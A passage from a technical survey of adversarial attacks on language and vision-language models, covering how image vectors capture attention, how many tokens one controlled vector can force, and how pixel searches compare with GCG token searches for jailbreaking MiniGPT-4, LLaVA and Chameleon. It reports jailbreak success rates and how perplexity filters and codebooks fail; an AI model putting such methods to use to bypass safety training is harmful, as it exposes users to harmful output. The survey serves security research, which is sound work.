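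In this example the hostile vector has less influence in cross-attention than in self-attention, but the comparison changes with prompt length. With 9,999 text keys at score 0, the vector's weight in self-attention drops to 0.04. Its weight in the Flamingo block stays at 0.40 because the text keys aren't in the softmax. The two weights are equal at about 600 competing text keys.

A longer prompt is still a weak defence in self-attention. An attacker who faces 100 times as many keys can recover the original weight by raising the score by the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6, though the encoder may not allow such a score. The weight also depends on the number of image vectors. With the 1,601 vectors of a small image in Llama 3.2 Vision, a single hostile key at score 6 would get a weight of only 0.20, before any gate.

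That dilution protects the user only if the attacker controls just part of the image, such as a sticker in a photographed scene. Someone who supplies the whole image controls all its vectors, and the cross-attention weights on those vectors always add up to one. The text supplies the queries, so it influences how the weight is divided among the vectors, but it can't change the total.

In self-attention, text can reduce the share of attention an image gets. If 64 image keys and 100 text keys all score 0, the image gets 0.39 of the weight. If every text key scores 2 instead, the image's share falls to 0.08. Training could teach a model that uses self-attention this way to prefer text in certain situations, but the corresponding control in Flamingo is the gate, which can't respond to the text's content.

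In self-attention, an image can take attention weight directly from the text. If an adversarial image vector takes 0.80 of a head's weight, the developer's instructions and the user's question share the remaining 0.20. A cross-attention layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the image doesn't directly take weight from the text in the self-attention layers. The image can still reduce the text's influence in later layers, because the addition changes the vectors at the text positions, and the next self-attention layer computes its queries, keys and values from them.

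### Changing keys and changing values

A hostile vector has two effects, because its key determines how much weight it gets and its value determines what it delivers. The output at one text position is

$$o = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the value at position $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. Suppose one component of each value measures how strongly it pushes the model towards agreeing to a request. The hostile value has 5 in this component and the 99 others have 0. If the hostile key also scores 0, it gets a hundredth of the weight and adds only 0.05 to the output. Raising its score to 6 increases the contribution to 4.0, although the value is the same as before. If the attacker keeps the key and changes the value from 5 to −5, attention goes to the same place but pushes the model just as strongly in the opposite direction.

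For small changes, calculus gives the two effects separately. Changing the value $v_j$ by a small amount changes the output by $w_j$ times that amount. Changing the score $s_j$ affects the output at the rate

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_j} = w_j\,(v_j - o)$$

The first result means that a vector with almost no weight contributes almost nothing to the output unless its value is very large. The second means that giving a vector more attention does not change the output if its value equals the mixture already there. If all the other values are equal, the output changes with the vector's score at a rate proportional to $w_j(1 - w_j)$, which is largest at a weight of 0.5 and close to zero when the weight is near 0 or 1. An attacker who starts from an ignored image patch therefore gets only a weak gradient signal for increasing its score.

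Only an attacker who can write to the KV cache can set keys and values separately. When the attack comes through an image, the model computes both from the same vector with fixed matrices. These matrices differ between heads, so a change to the vector that attracts attention in one head may reduce it in another or alter the output of a third. In LLaVA, the image vectors also change from layer to layer before the model computes the next keys and values, while every block in Flamingo uses the same 64 vectors. An attack on either design has to find pixels whose combined effect across all heads and layers is useful.

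### Llama 3.2 Vision and LLaVA under the same attack

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, from December 2025, compared these designs under attack, using LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision. The attack used PGD with full access to the weights. It was untargeted, meaning that it tried to make the models' answers worse rather than to produce a particular output. The test used 500 questions about photographs from the VQA v2 dataset and counted an answer as correct if it matched a human answer, contained one, or was contained in one.

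| Largest pixel change | LLaVA-1.5 accuracy | Share of clean accuracy lost | Llama 3.2 Vision accuracy | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | – | 42.8% | – |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 8% | 36.2% | 15% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 10% | 33.0% | 23% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 12% | 36.2% | 15% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 23% | 37.4% | 13% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 41% | 31.4% | 25% |

(In the last run, Llama's clean accuracy was 41.6%, because the researchers had to restart it with a new sample.)

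The paper measures robustness by percentage points lost. LLaVA lost up to 36.0 points and Llama at most 10.4, at a budget of 4/255, so the paper calls Llama more robust in this setup and tentatively suggests cross-attention as one of the reasons. However, Llama started with far fewer correct answers. As a share of clean accuracy, it lost more than LLaVA at 2/255, 8/255 and 16/255, the budgets at which a person might not notice the changes. It did better by this measure only at the two largest budgets.

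Llama scores only 42.8% on clean images, whereas Meta reports 75.2% for the model on the full VQA v2 dataset. The paper attributes most of the gap to its own setup, such as how the prompts were formatted or the images prepared. Because the model gets most questions wrong even without an attack, its results can't show how well a properly configured version would resist one. The questions it does answer correctly may also be ones that depend little on the image.

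The attack on Llama also seems to have been weak. Any image allowed under a budget of 4/255 is also allowed under 128/255, so a perfect search would do at least as much damage with the larger budget. Yet Llama scored 32.4% at the smaller budget and 37.4% at the larger. Chance may explain part of the difference, since the reported sampling error is 3 to 4 points, but the search probably also missed more damaging images.

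Even with a better baseline and a stronger attack, the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of cross-attention, because the two models differ in other ways that could affect robustness. LLaVA's language model has 13 billion parameters, while Llama's has 8 billion. Llama has the larger image encoder, and Meta trained it on about 6 billion pairs of images and text. The paper gives 595,000 pairs and 158,000 instruction examples for LLaVA, but those figures are for the original version. The tested version was fine-tuned on 665,000 examples, according to *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning*, which is still far fewer than Meta used.

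Cross-attention doesn't prevent attacks. The same paper describes experiments by Schlarmann and Hein (2023) on OpenFlamingo, an open version of Flamingo, in which pixel changes of at most 1/255 were enough to control the captions it generated.

To find out whether cross-attention helps against attacks, researchers would need to run equally strong searches on models that have the same encoder, language model and training data and differ only in how the image enters. This would give a much clearer answer than comparing two finished products. Alayrac and colleagues made similar controlled changes to Flamingo to study accuracy. When they replaced the gated blocks of the smallest model with ordinary cross-attention, its overall score fell from 70.7 to 66.9.

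## How much output one controlled vector can determine

Attention can carry an adversarial vector to the position where the model predicts its next token, but the vector must also contain enough information to determine the tokens that follow. Fort measured how many tokens one vector can determine when the attacker writes activations directly. Few outsiders can do that, so the measurements are best treated as an upper bound for attacks through images and documents.

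### A law from counting bits

Suppose an attacker wants the model to continue a text with $t$ particular tokens. A vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^t$ different continuations, so specifying one of them takes $t \log_2 V$ bits. The attacker controls the vectors at $a$ positions, each made of $d$ numbers of $p$ bits, and can therefore set $a\,d\,p$ bits.

Fort assumes that fixing one output bit always takes the same number of input bits, the attack resistance χ. The longest continuation the attacker can dictate, $t_{\max}$, is then the one that uses up all the input bits:

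$$\chi \, t_{\max} \log_2 V = a\,d\,p$$

Solving for $t_{\max}$ gives

$$t_{\max} = \kappa a, \qquad \kappa = \frac{d\,p}{\chi \log_2 V}$$

where κ, the attack multiplier, is the number of output tokens per controlled position.

An attacker may be able to change only a fraction $f$ of the numbers in each vector, which reduces the input bits by that factor. Or a single perturbation may have to work in $n$ contexts at once, with a different target in each, so that the same input bits have to fix $n$ times as many tokens. With both changes, the law becomes

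$$t_{\max} = \frac{\kappa f a}{n}$$

Pythia-70M, a small open model, has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, so $\log_2 V$ is about 15.6. Its vectors have 512 numbers of 16 bits, and Fort reports χ = 21.7. The formula gives

$$\kappa = \frac{512 \times 16}{21.7 \times 15.6} \approx 24.2$$

This matches the κ that Fort measured, but the match confirms only the arithmetic, because Fort calculated χ from κ. The real tests are whether $t_{\max}$ grows in proportion to $fa/n$ and whether χ is similar in different models.

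### Results on eight models

Fort ran the experiment on eight open models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The context and the target were random tokens, so knowledge of language could not help the model predict the target. Fort added a perturbation to the vectors directly after the embedding table and adjusted it with 300 steps of gradient search to make the target more probable.

To score a run, Fort measured the share of target tokens that were the model's top choice when given the correct preceding tokens. This share falls as the target gets longer. Fort fitted an S-shaped curve to the results and defined $t_{\max}$ as the length at which the share is 50%, a threshold the paper calls arbitrary. A multiplier of 24 therefore means that with a target of 24 tokens, only about 12 of them are the model's top choice.

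| Model | Numbers per vector ($d$) | Multiplier κ | Resistance χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |

The proportionality holds well for some models. On Pythia-1.4B, $t_{\max}$ was 124 tokens with one controlled position, 262 with two, 511 with four and 910 with eight. When one perturbation had to work in eight contexts, $t_{\max}$ was 16.8 tokens in each, or 134 in total. Across these runs, the total number of tokens per controlled position stayed between 114 and 141, although $a/n$ varied by a factor of 64. Phi-1 fits less well, since four positions gave 6.5 times as many tokens as one.

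The evidence for a constant χ is weaker. Fort calls it "remarkably stable" at about 16 to 25, but that range holds only for the Pythia models. Across all eight models, χ ranges from 15 to 49. Pythia-1.4B, Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have vectors of the same length and nearly the same vocabulary size, so a constant χ should give them nearly the same multiplier, but their multipliers are 128, 43 and 78. Pythia-2.8B has longer vectors than Pythia-1.4B but a lower multiplier.

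Some of the numbers in the paper are inconsistent. For Pythia-1.4B, the main text gives κ as 119 and the table gives it as 128.4. The lower figure comes from runs that varied only $a$ and $n$, while the higher one includes runs that varied $f$. With 119, χ would be 17.6 instead of 16.3. For Pythia-160M, the plot shows 31.2 and the table shows 36.2, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

### Distance and unknown questions

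In most of these runs, the attacker controlled every position in the context, so no user text came between the attack and its target. Fort also tested Pythia-70M with random tokens in between. κ stayed near 24 for up to about 100 tokens, then fell in proportion to the logarithm of the distance, to about 8 at 2,000 tokens. It may have fallen because a longer prompt dilutes attention, but Fort didn't test this.

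The search tuned each perturbation to a fully known context, but someone who plants an image or a document in advance usually doesn't know what the user will ask. The runs with several contexts are closer to that situation, and in them the number of controlled tokens per context fell roughly as $1/n$ for $n$ contexts. This result probably underestimates the control available to an attacker who wants the same sentence in every conversation, because each context in those runs had its own random target. With one shared target, the number of output bits to fix doesn't grow with the number of contexts, although a single vector still has to work in all of them.

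### Tokens against activations

Fort also attacked Pythia-70M by replacing tokens at the start of a random 40-token context. The search tried every vocabulary entry at the first position, kept the best one and moved on to the next. Forcing one chosen output token took 11.7 input tokens on average, forcing two took 16.7 and four took 33.4. Fort averages these results into a multiplier of about 0.12 output tokens per input token. This average gives the most weight to the least precise of the three measurements, and the usual weighting would give about 0.09.

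An input token and an output token carry the same number of bits, so χ for tokens is simply 1/κ:

| Attack on Pythia-70M | Bits per position | κ | χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing tokens | 15.6 | 0.12 | 8.3 |
| Changing activations | 8,192 | 24.2 | 21.7 |

Controlling the activations at one position determined about 200 times as much output as controlling one token. Per bit, however, tokens were 2.6 times as effective as activations. Fort finds this plausible because the model learned from tokens and never saw arbitrary vectors in training. In an earlier version of the paper, Fort concludes that tokenisation is in some sense a powerful defence because it gives the attacker so few bits to control. Attackers can bypass that defence by using images and encoded documents.

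If χ were the same for both channels, activations would be about 525 times as strong per position. Fort regards the measured factor of 200 as good agreement for a simple theory. The agreement depends on how many of the 16 bits in each number have any effect. If only about six did, χ would be 8.3 for both attacks and the law would hold exactly. Fort doesn't measure how many do, so a fairly wide range of results could fit the law.

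### Limits of the comparison

The token search gives only a lower bound on what tokens can do. It never revisits a token once chosen, so it can miss combinations whose parts look unpromising on their own. Bhargava and colleagues, working with larger models and ordinary text, found cases in which four tokens could force even a very unlikely next token. A better search would narrow the gap per position but increase the advantage of tokens per bit, so the results would agree less well with Fort's law.

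A better token search could not close the per-position gap between token attacks and activation attacks. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are only $V^a$ ways to fill $a$ positions, so no search can make $a$ tokens produce every possible target longer than $a$ tokens. Activation attacks on Pythia-70M controlled about 24 output tokens per position at the 50% threshold, far above this limit of one.

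The activation attack, as described, sets no limit on the size of the perturbation, an advantage that image attackers usually lack. In one of Fort's examples, the prompt is "A simple math problem: 1 + 2 =". Changing 25 of the 1,024 numbers in the first word's vector, one of them by more than 8, makes the model answer "turtle". Changing all 1,024 makes it recite 40 tokens of a poem. The earlier version lists size-limited perturbations as future work. It also says that attacks on later layers worked equally well, but gives no figures.

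The models are also tiny by current standards. Later work with larger models found that a single vector can determine much longer texts.

### One vector, 1,568 tokens

Kuratov and colleagues trained single vectors to make a frozen model reproduce a text, allowing up to 5,000 search steps compared with Fort's 300. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector could make the model reproduce up to 1,568 tokens from books or fan fiction, or up to 792 tokens of random words.

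These figures come from a teacher-forced test, in which the model receives the correct preceding text at each position, even if its earlier predictions were wrong. The test checks only the model's top choice for the next token. A length counts as successful if accuracy exceeds 99%, which allows up to 15 errors in 1,568 tokens. Kuratov and colleagues tested a fixed list of lengths for prose, and the next length after 1,568 was 2,048, so the actual limit may lie between them.

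The model could have predicted many tokens of a novel without help. To isolate the vector's contribution, Kuratov and colleagues compute the information gain

$$C_H = H_{\text{without}} - H_{\text{with}}, \qquad H = -\sum_i \log_2 P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th token of the text and $H$ measures how uncertain the model is about the whole text, with or without the vector in front. A token with probability 1/8 contributes 3 bits to $H$. If the vector raises that probability almost to 1, it has supplied about 3 bits.

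For Llama-3.1-8B, a vector has 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits. The results are averages over the texts:

| Text | Longest text at 99% accuracy | Information gain | Share of the vector's bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old books | 1,568 tokens | 4,866 bits | 7.4% |
| New fan fiction | 1,568 tokens | 4,769 bits | 7.3% |
| Random words | 792 tokens | 4,541 bits | 6.9% |

As with the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the gain hardly depends on the kind of text. Prose can be twice as long as random words because the model can already predict much of what comes next. This probably helps attackers, who usually want fluent sentences. An earlier version of Fort's paper reports no big difference between random and natural targets in initial tests. Kuratov and colleagues also found only a small difference for Pythia-1.4B, with 160 tokens for books and 139 for random words. The advantage for prose is larger with the Llama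 models, which are better at predicting text.

Both experiments tested Pythia-1.4B, so their results can be compared. At Fort's threshold, half of 128 random tokens are correct, which amounts to about 1,000 bits. Kuratov and colleagues measured a gain of 1,108 bits on random words. For the other three Pythia models that both tested, their figures are 15% to 77% higher than those calculated the same way from Fort's results. Their longer search may explain some of the difference.

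Capacity also grows almost linearly with the number of vectors, as in Fort's law. Llama-3.2-1B could reproduce 512 tokens from a single vector and 7,168 from 16 vectors, or 448 per vector. Kuratov and colleagues obtained comparable results with Mamba models, which don't use attention, so the capacity isn't unique to transformers.

So few of the bits may count partly because many vectors produce the same output. When Kuratov and colleagues repeated the search for the same text from different starting points, they often found vectors about as dissimilar as those for different texts. If a huge number of vectors produce the same output, the bits that distinguish them add no control over it. This redundancy can still help an attacker, who needs to find only one of these vectors, and it prevents a defender from protecting a model by blocking a particular one.

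### When the first token is wrong

In real use, a model continues from its own output, so if the first token is wrong, every later prediction depends on text the attacker didn't plan for. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found that this often ruins the result. In one set of runs on three Llama models, vectors reached about 99% accuracy in the teacher-forced test, but less than 1% of the text was correct when the models wrote freely. Nearly all the errors in the teacher-forced test were in the first two tokens.

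In another test, 1,568-token texts on Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.96% with teacher forcing but 40% in free generation. The free-generation scores had a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, about the largest possible with an average of 40%, so most texts must have come out almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong.

Tarasov and colleagues avoided the problem by extending the target one token at a time, and only after the model had reproduced everything so far without error. Llama-3.1-8B could then write an average of 1,438 tokens of a book (standard deviation 380). The information gain was 4,391 bits, or 6.7% of the vector's capacity. Kuratov and colleagues' capacity estimate was therefore roughly right, although their 99% criterion did not ensure that the model would write the text by itself. *Memory Tokens* (2025) also describes an unchanged model that regenerates a text word by word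 from one trained vector.

In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) removed the feedback and had the model predict all the tokens in a single pass. They used two trained vectors, one at the first position and copies of the other at all the rest. At 99% accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B produced up to 724 tokens of prose or 512 tokens of random words. The input contained none of the target text, so the information about it had to come from the two vectors. But the method needs as many input positions as there are output tokens, so it is less practical for an attacker who controls only a few.

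A vector that makes a model produce a long text also makes it worse at other tasks. Tarasov and colleagues placed such vectors before questions from HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how well a model can continue a passage. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, where guessing gives 25%, even though the original passage was still in the prompt. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge for which the model had to write its answers, accuracy dropped almost to zero. A random vector did little harm. This damage would matter to an attacker who wants the model to seem normal until a certain question comes up, but may not matter to one who only wants it to recite a fixed text.

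The trained vector attracted 20% to 60% of the attention in some intermediate layers. Tarasov and colleagues blocked attention to it one layer at a time and found that the layers where it attracted the most attention mattered little. Blocking attention to it in the first several layers brought accuracy on HellaSwag back to normal and largely destroyed the model's ability to reproduce the text. A defence based on unusually high attention might detect such a vector, but could do so in layers where the vector has already had its effect.

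### Does a mismatch in dimensions explain adversarial examples?

Fort sees the scaling law as support for a general explanation of adversarial examples. An image classifier may take in 150,528 pixel values and choose among only 1,000 classes. With so many input directions and so few possible outputs, the regions of different classes are likely to touch almost everywhere, so a small step in the right direction can change the predicted class. Experimenters can test this idea on language models because they can vary both the size of the input, through the number of controlled positions, and the size of the output, through the length of the target.

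The linear growth of $t_{\max}$ is consistent with this explanation but is weak evidence for it. Any channel of limited capacity would show similar growth, because twice as many vectors can carry twice as much information. The explanation also concerns small changes to ordinary inputs, whereas Fort's perturbations could be any size. The experiments measure how much a vector can convey, but they do not measure how far it has to move from an ordinary vector to convey it.

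Fort also notes that all successful attacks had a χ above 1. Whatever causes adversarial examples, this must be true when the attacker has to reproduce arbitrary random targets in full, because there can't be more reachable outputs than inputs.

Tarasov and colleagues provide evidence that the number of layers matters as well as dimension. They cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first few layers, retrained it briefly and measured how many tokens one vector could hold. The vector had 4,096 numbers throughout, but capacity rose from 97 tokens with one layer to 184 with two, 400 with four and 1,438 with the full 32. Four Qwen and SmolLM models mostly showed the same trend, although SmolLM2-1.7B had a higher capacity with eight layers than with all 24. If χ depended only on the sizes of the input and output spaces, removing layers would not change it this much.

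Research on images also supports a modified version of the idea. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, reduced the same pictures to several resolutions and attacked classifiers at each. Attacks needed a smaller average change per pixel at higher resolutions. Forcing a particular wrong answer took only slightly more change than causing any wrong answer, and this difference shrank as resolution rose. That matters for attacks on language models, which usually aim at a particular output.

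They also found that several proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable don't apply to their data, because the proofs assume that the images of a class are spread fairly evenly through the space of possible images. In their data, each class occupied a region whose volume shrank exponentially as resolution increased. They leave open whether geometry or the design of neural networks is the main cause of adversarial examples.

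Fort has since helped develop a different version of the explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026). The paper studied the set of all images that a network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence. For a standard network trained on small pictures with 3,072 pixel values, this set extended in about 3,060 dimensions. By the same measure, natural pictures of one class varied in only about 10. A set that extends in almost every dimension comes close to every other image, which would explain why a small change is enough to move an image into it.

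Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets resisted attacks better. Accuracy under attack ranged from 0% to more than 70%. The ratio of input to output dimensions can't explain these differences, because all 18 networks had 3,072 inputs and ten classes. The newer measure, the dimension of the sets, depends on what a network has learned, but its correlation with robustness doesn't establish the cause. Salvatore and colleagues leave the extension to language models for future work.

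*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation, based on how networks store information. Networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap, and a push along one also moves the others. In artificial tasks where the researchers could control the amount of overlap, overlap alone was enough to make a network vulnerable. The paper presents this as a complement to other explanations. It could also fit language models, whose vectors have to represent far more concepts than they have numbers.

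Repeating Fort's experiment with a limit on the size of the perturbation would better test the dimension hypothesis. If the regions for different outputs touch almost everywhere, even small perturbations should be enough to produce short targets, and longer targets should require larger ones.

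## Searching over pixels compared with choosing tokens

An attacker benefits from a channel's capacity only if a search can find an input that works. Pixels are much easier to search than tokens because they can change gradually. In published comparisons, image attacks needed less computation than text attacks and often succeeded more often. Gradual change doesn't explain all of this advantage, because an image can fill many more positions than a short suffix, and the text attacks used search methods that researchers have since improved.

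### Small steps and single swaps

Suppose an attacker controls one vector of two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and the loss is

$$L(x,y) = (x-3)^2 + 4(y-1)^2$$

As before, a lower loss makes the attacker's target more likely. The search starts at (0, 0), where the loss is 13 and the gradient is (−6, −8). Both slopes are negative, so raising either number lowers the loss. An attacker who can choose any values subtracts a tenth of the gradient from the starting point and moves to (0.6, 0.8), where the loss is 5.92. A second step lowers the loss to 3.69, and after 20 steps it is about 0.001.

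Now suppose that the vocabulary has only four tokens, at the points in the table below, and that the attacker starts from token A. The gradient at A gives an estimate of the loss for any other token $v$:

$$L(v) \approx L(A) + \nabla L(A) \cdot (v - A)$$

| Token | Position | Estimated loss | Real loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 13 | 13 |
| B | (3, 3) | −29 | 16 |
| C | (5, 0) | −17 | 8 |
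| D | (1, 4) | −25 | 40 |

Only C has a lower loss than A, yet the estimates rank it behind B and D. The estimates are also negative, which is impossible for a sum of squares. They are wrong because the slope at A is a poor guide to the loss at points so far away, so the attacker has to compute the real loss of each candidate. Even the best token, C, has a loss of 8, which is higher than the loss the first attacker reached in one step.

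Searching freely and then switching to the closest token doesn't work here either. The loss is lowest at (3, 1), but the closest token to that point is B, which has a loss of 16, higher than the loss at the start.

GCG has the same problem in thousands of dimensions, which is why it runs the model on every candidate it samples. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces GCG's gradient with a prediction that takes less computation, but the method still needs these runs, called forward passes, which make each step slow to compute. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one GCG step on Llama 3.1 8B takes an average of 3.3 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations, about 100 times as many as processing the prompt once.

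An image attack can adjust every pixel at once after a single forward pass and a single backward pass, which computes the gradient.

### The first comparisons

In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) compared searching over pixels with choosing tokens on MiniGPT-4, which turns an image into 32 vectors. They looked for an image that made the model more likely to write 66 hateful sentences. They then tested whether the image also worked as a jailbreak, an input that gets a safety-trained model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

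For the text version, they replaced the 32 image vectors with 32 tokens of the attacker's choice and kept the loss, the sentences and the number of steps the same. The token search used an older method than GCG and took about 12 times as much computation. It ended with a higher loss than the image attack, even when the image was restricted to a budget of 16/255.

Qi and colleagues then gave the model 40 harmful requests, sampled ten answers to each and checked them by hand. The table shows the share of harmful answers:

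| Type of request | Ordinary image | Altered image, ε = 16/255 | Altered image, any pixels | 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on social groups | 26.2% | 61.5% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 58.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

The unrestricted image did best in every row. The text attack beat the restricted image on disinformation but did worse than an ordinary picture on violence and crime. Qi and colleagues caution that better token searches could narrow the gap.

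Because pixels can be changed gradually, an attacker who can't compute gradients can estimate them by changing the pixels slightly and observing the effect. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026) used this method on MiniGPT-4. When the pixels could take any value, its success rates were within four percentage points of the gradient attack's in all four categories. When changes to the pixels were limited, its success rates ranged from 23 points lower than the gradient attack's to 16 points higher.

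*Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2024) compared image attacks to GCG text attacks on a LLaVA model built on Llama-2-13B-Chat. Each attack aimed to make the model write one exact sentence whatever the user asked, copy the user's prompt into an email command, or comply with harmful requests.

| Attack | Exact sentence | Copied prompt | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, 32 tokens | 13.5% | 0% | 82% |
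| Image, ε = 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Image, ε = 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| Image, ε = 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% |
| Image, any pixels | 100% | 100% | 64% |

Images had the largest advantage when the output had to be exact. The scoring exaggerates this advantage for the fixed sentence, because most of GCG's outputs contained the sentence but counted as failures for continuing with extra tokens. On harmful requests, GCG did better than the unrestricted image. Bailey and colleagues suggest that the less restricted images fitted their training goal too closely, so the model repeated the expected opening and never answered the request.

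The two attacks probably didn't control the same number of positions. Bailey and colleagues chose 32 tokens for GCG because, they write, LLaVA converts an image into 32 tokens, but other details in their paper suggest 256. They report that a 60 × 60 pixel patch covers 7% of the image, so the image measures about 224 × 224 pixels. Their encoder divides the image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, and LLaVA passes on one vector for each, which makes 256. The image attack would then have had eight times as many positions as GCG.

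Continuous search is even faster when the attacker adjusts embeddings directly instead of going through an encoder. Schwinn and colleagues needed nine steps on average to make a model begin a harmful answer this way, which they describe as four orders of magnitude faster than comparable token attacks.

### Images that become tokens

Chameleon, a model family from Meta, seems to take this advantage away. Its encoder turns an image into 1,024 vectors and then replaces each with the nearest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, write this step as

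$$q_i = \arg\min_k \|h_i - e_k\|_2$$

where $h_i$ is the encoder's vector at position $i$, $e_k$ is entry $k$ of the codebook, and $q_i$ is the number of the nearest entry. The language model receives only the entries with these numbers. A small change to a pixel usually leaves every nearest entry the same, so the loss doesn't change at all and the gradient is zero. If a vector crosses the boundary between two entries, the code jumps. In neither case does the gradient tell the attacker which way to move.

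Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, avoided this problem by training a small network as a smooth approximation of the step. One version maps each encoder vector directly to a vector in the language model's input space. The other predicts a probability for each code and gives the language model the corresponding mixture of embeddings. At first, the second version put nearly all the probability on one code, so the gradients for the others vanished. Spreading the probabilities more evenly raised the success rate from 12.9% to 71.3%.

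Rando and colleagues prepared one image for each of 80 harmful requests. The attack could use any pixel values and was meant to make the model begin by agreeing to the specific request. For comparison, they also ran GCG with 20 tokens. Without an attack, the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon gave unsafe answers to 2.5% of the requests.

| Attack | Positions | Success with the imitation in place | Success on the unmodified model |
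|---|---|---|---|
| Image, mixture of codes | 1,024 | 71.3% | 47.5% |
| Image, direct vectors | 1,024 | 70.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 20 | – | 63.8% |

The paper concludes that images outperform text, but their success rates were 71.3% and 63.8%, a difference of only six requests out of 80. More importantly, the image result comes from a model in which the imitation still replaced the real tokenizer, and someone who uploads an image to a service can't make that replacement. With the real tokenizer restored, the better of the two image attacks worked on 38 requests, while GCG worked on 51.

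The drop from 70.0% to 0% happened because the direct version of the imitation could produce vectors that don't correspond to any code, and the attack depended on those vectors. The mixture version stayed closer to real codes, so the attack kept part of its effect.

Rando and colleagues also estimate the computation each attack requires. Successful attacks of both kinds took about 100 steps. Each image step needs one forward and one backward pass over 1,024 positions, whereas each GCG step needs one backward pass over 20 tokens and 512 forward passes, one for each candidate. They assume that a backward pass takes three times as much computation as a forward pass. The image attack then takes the equivalent of about 400,000 single-token forward passes and GCG about 1,060,000, a ratio of 2.65, which the paper rounds to three.

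This estimate probably understates the saving because it leaves out the request and the target answer, which GCG has to process again for every candidate. If they add 50 tokens, the image attack needs about an eighth of the compute GCG does. But the saving is much less useful than the table's third column suggests, since an attack on the unmodified model succeeds less often.

A codebook still offers little protection. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked newer image tokenizers using a straight-through estimator. The model receives the real codes in the forward pass, but the attacker's software computes the backward pass as if the replacement step had left the vector unchanged. The gradient is therefore approximate, but the search always measures the loss on the real codes rather than an imitation of them.

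In a model that combines the UniTok tokenizer with Llama-2-7B, pixel changes of at most 2/255 cut average accuracy on three sets of questions about images from 66.9% to 10.0%. Making answers wrong is easier than making a model comply with a harmful request, but in some examples changes of at most 4/255 also made the model write a sentence the attacker had chosen.

The encoder affects robustness more than the codebook does. Bhagwatkar and colleagues retrained only the encoder to produce similar vectors for clean and attacked images. In one version, accuracy under the same attack rose to 47.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 66.9% to 59.1%.

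### Perplexity and a defence trained on text

One way to detect token attacks is to measure perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. GCG's suffixes are usually strings of unrelated tokens, and Rando and colleagues found that these suffixes raised the average perplexity per token by 2.51. Chameleon also predicts image tokens, so the same measure works for images. On average, the attack images scored 1.14 to 1.21 lower than ordinary images, so a filter that blocks improbable prompts would let them through.

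This finding is more informative for the mixture version than for the direct version. Perplexity can only be computed on real tokens, and the direct version's images don't work once the tokenizer has turned them into tokens. A low perplexity for those tokens is therefore weak evidence about the direct attack, which doesn't use them.

The other defence, Circuit Breakers, trains a model so that its internal representations break down when it starts to produce harmful content. The training used only text, but the defence also worked against images. Rando and colleagues prepared new attacks with full access to the defended model and again left the imitation in place, which favoured the attacker. The success rate of the mixture version fell from 71.3% to 0%, and that of the direct version fell from 70.0% to 3.8%. GCG's success rate fell less, from 63.8% to 10.0%.

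The defence probably carries over because it acts on internal states, which an attack has to influence whichever way it enters. A drawback was that the defended model often produced gibberish. The researchers excluded answers with more than 15 special characters so that the automatic judges wouldn't count them as successful attacks.

Rando and colleagues also tried one image on many requests. An image prepared on ten requests with the direct version worked on 72.5% of the 80 others, compared with 50.0% for a GCG suffix prepared in the same way. The Circuit Breakers defence reduced these rates to 6.3% and 5.0%. Editing the undefended model's activations to remove the direction associated with refusal worked slightly better than the image, at 73.8%, when the researchers identified the direction from ten requests. The rate rose to 81.3% when they used 20.

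### Continuity, positions and weak text search

To measure the effect of continuity alone, both searches need the same objective and the same number of positions. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, did this with a harmless task, making small models answer English questions in German. Akar added a steering vector to the activations just before the answer and recorded the result. Each search then looked for a suffix of 20 positions that would produce the same activations, using either real tokens or free vectors. The table shows how many of 30 questions received a German answer:

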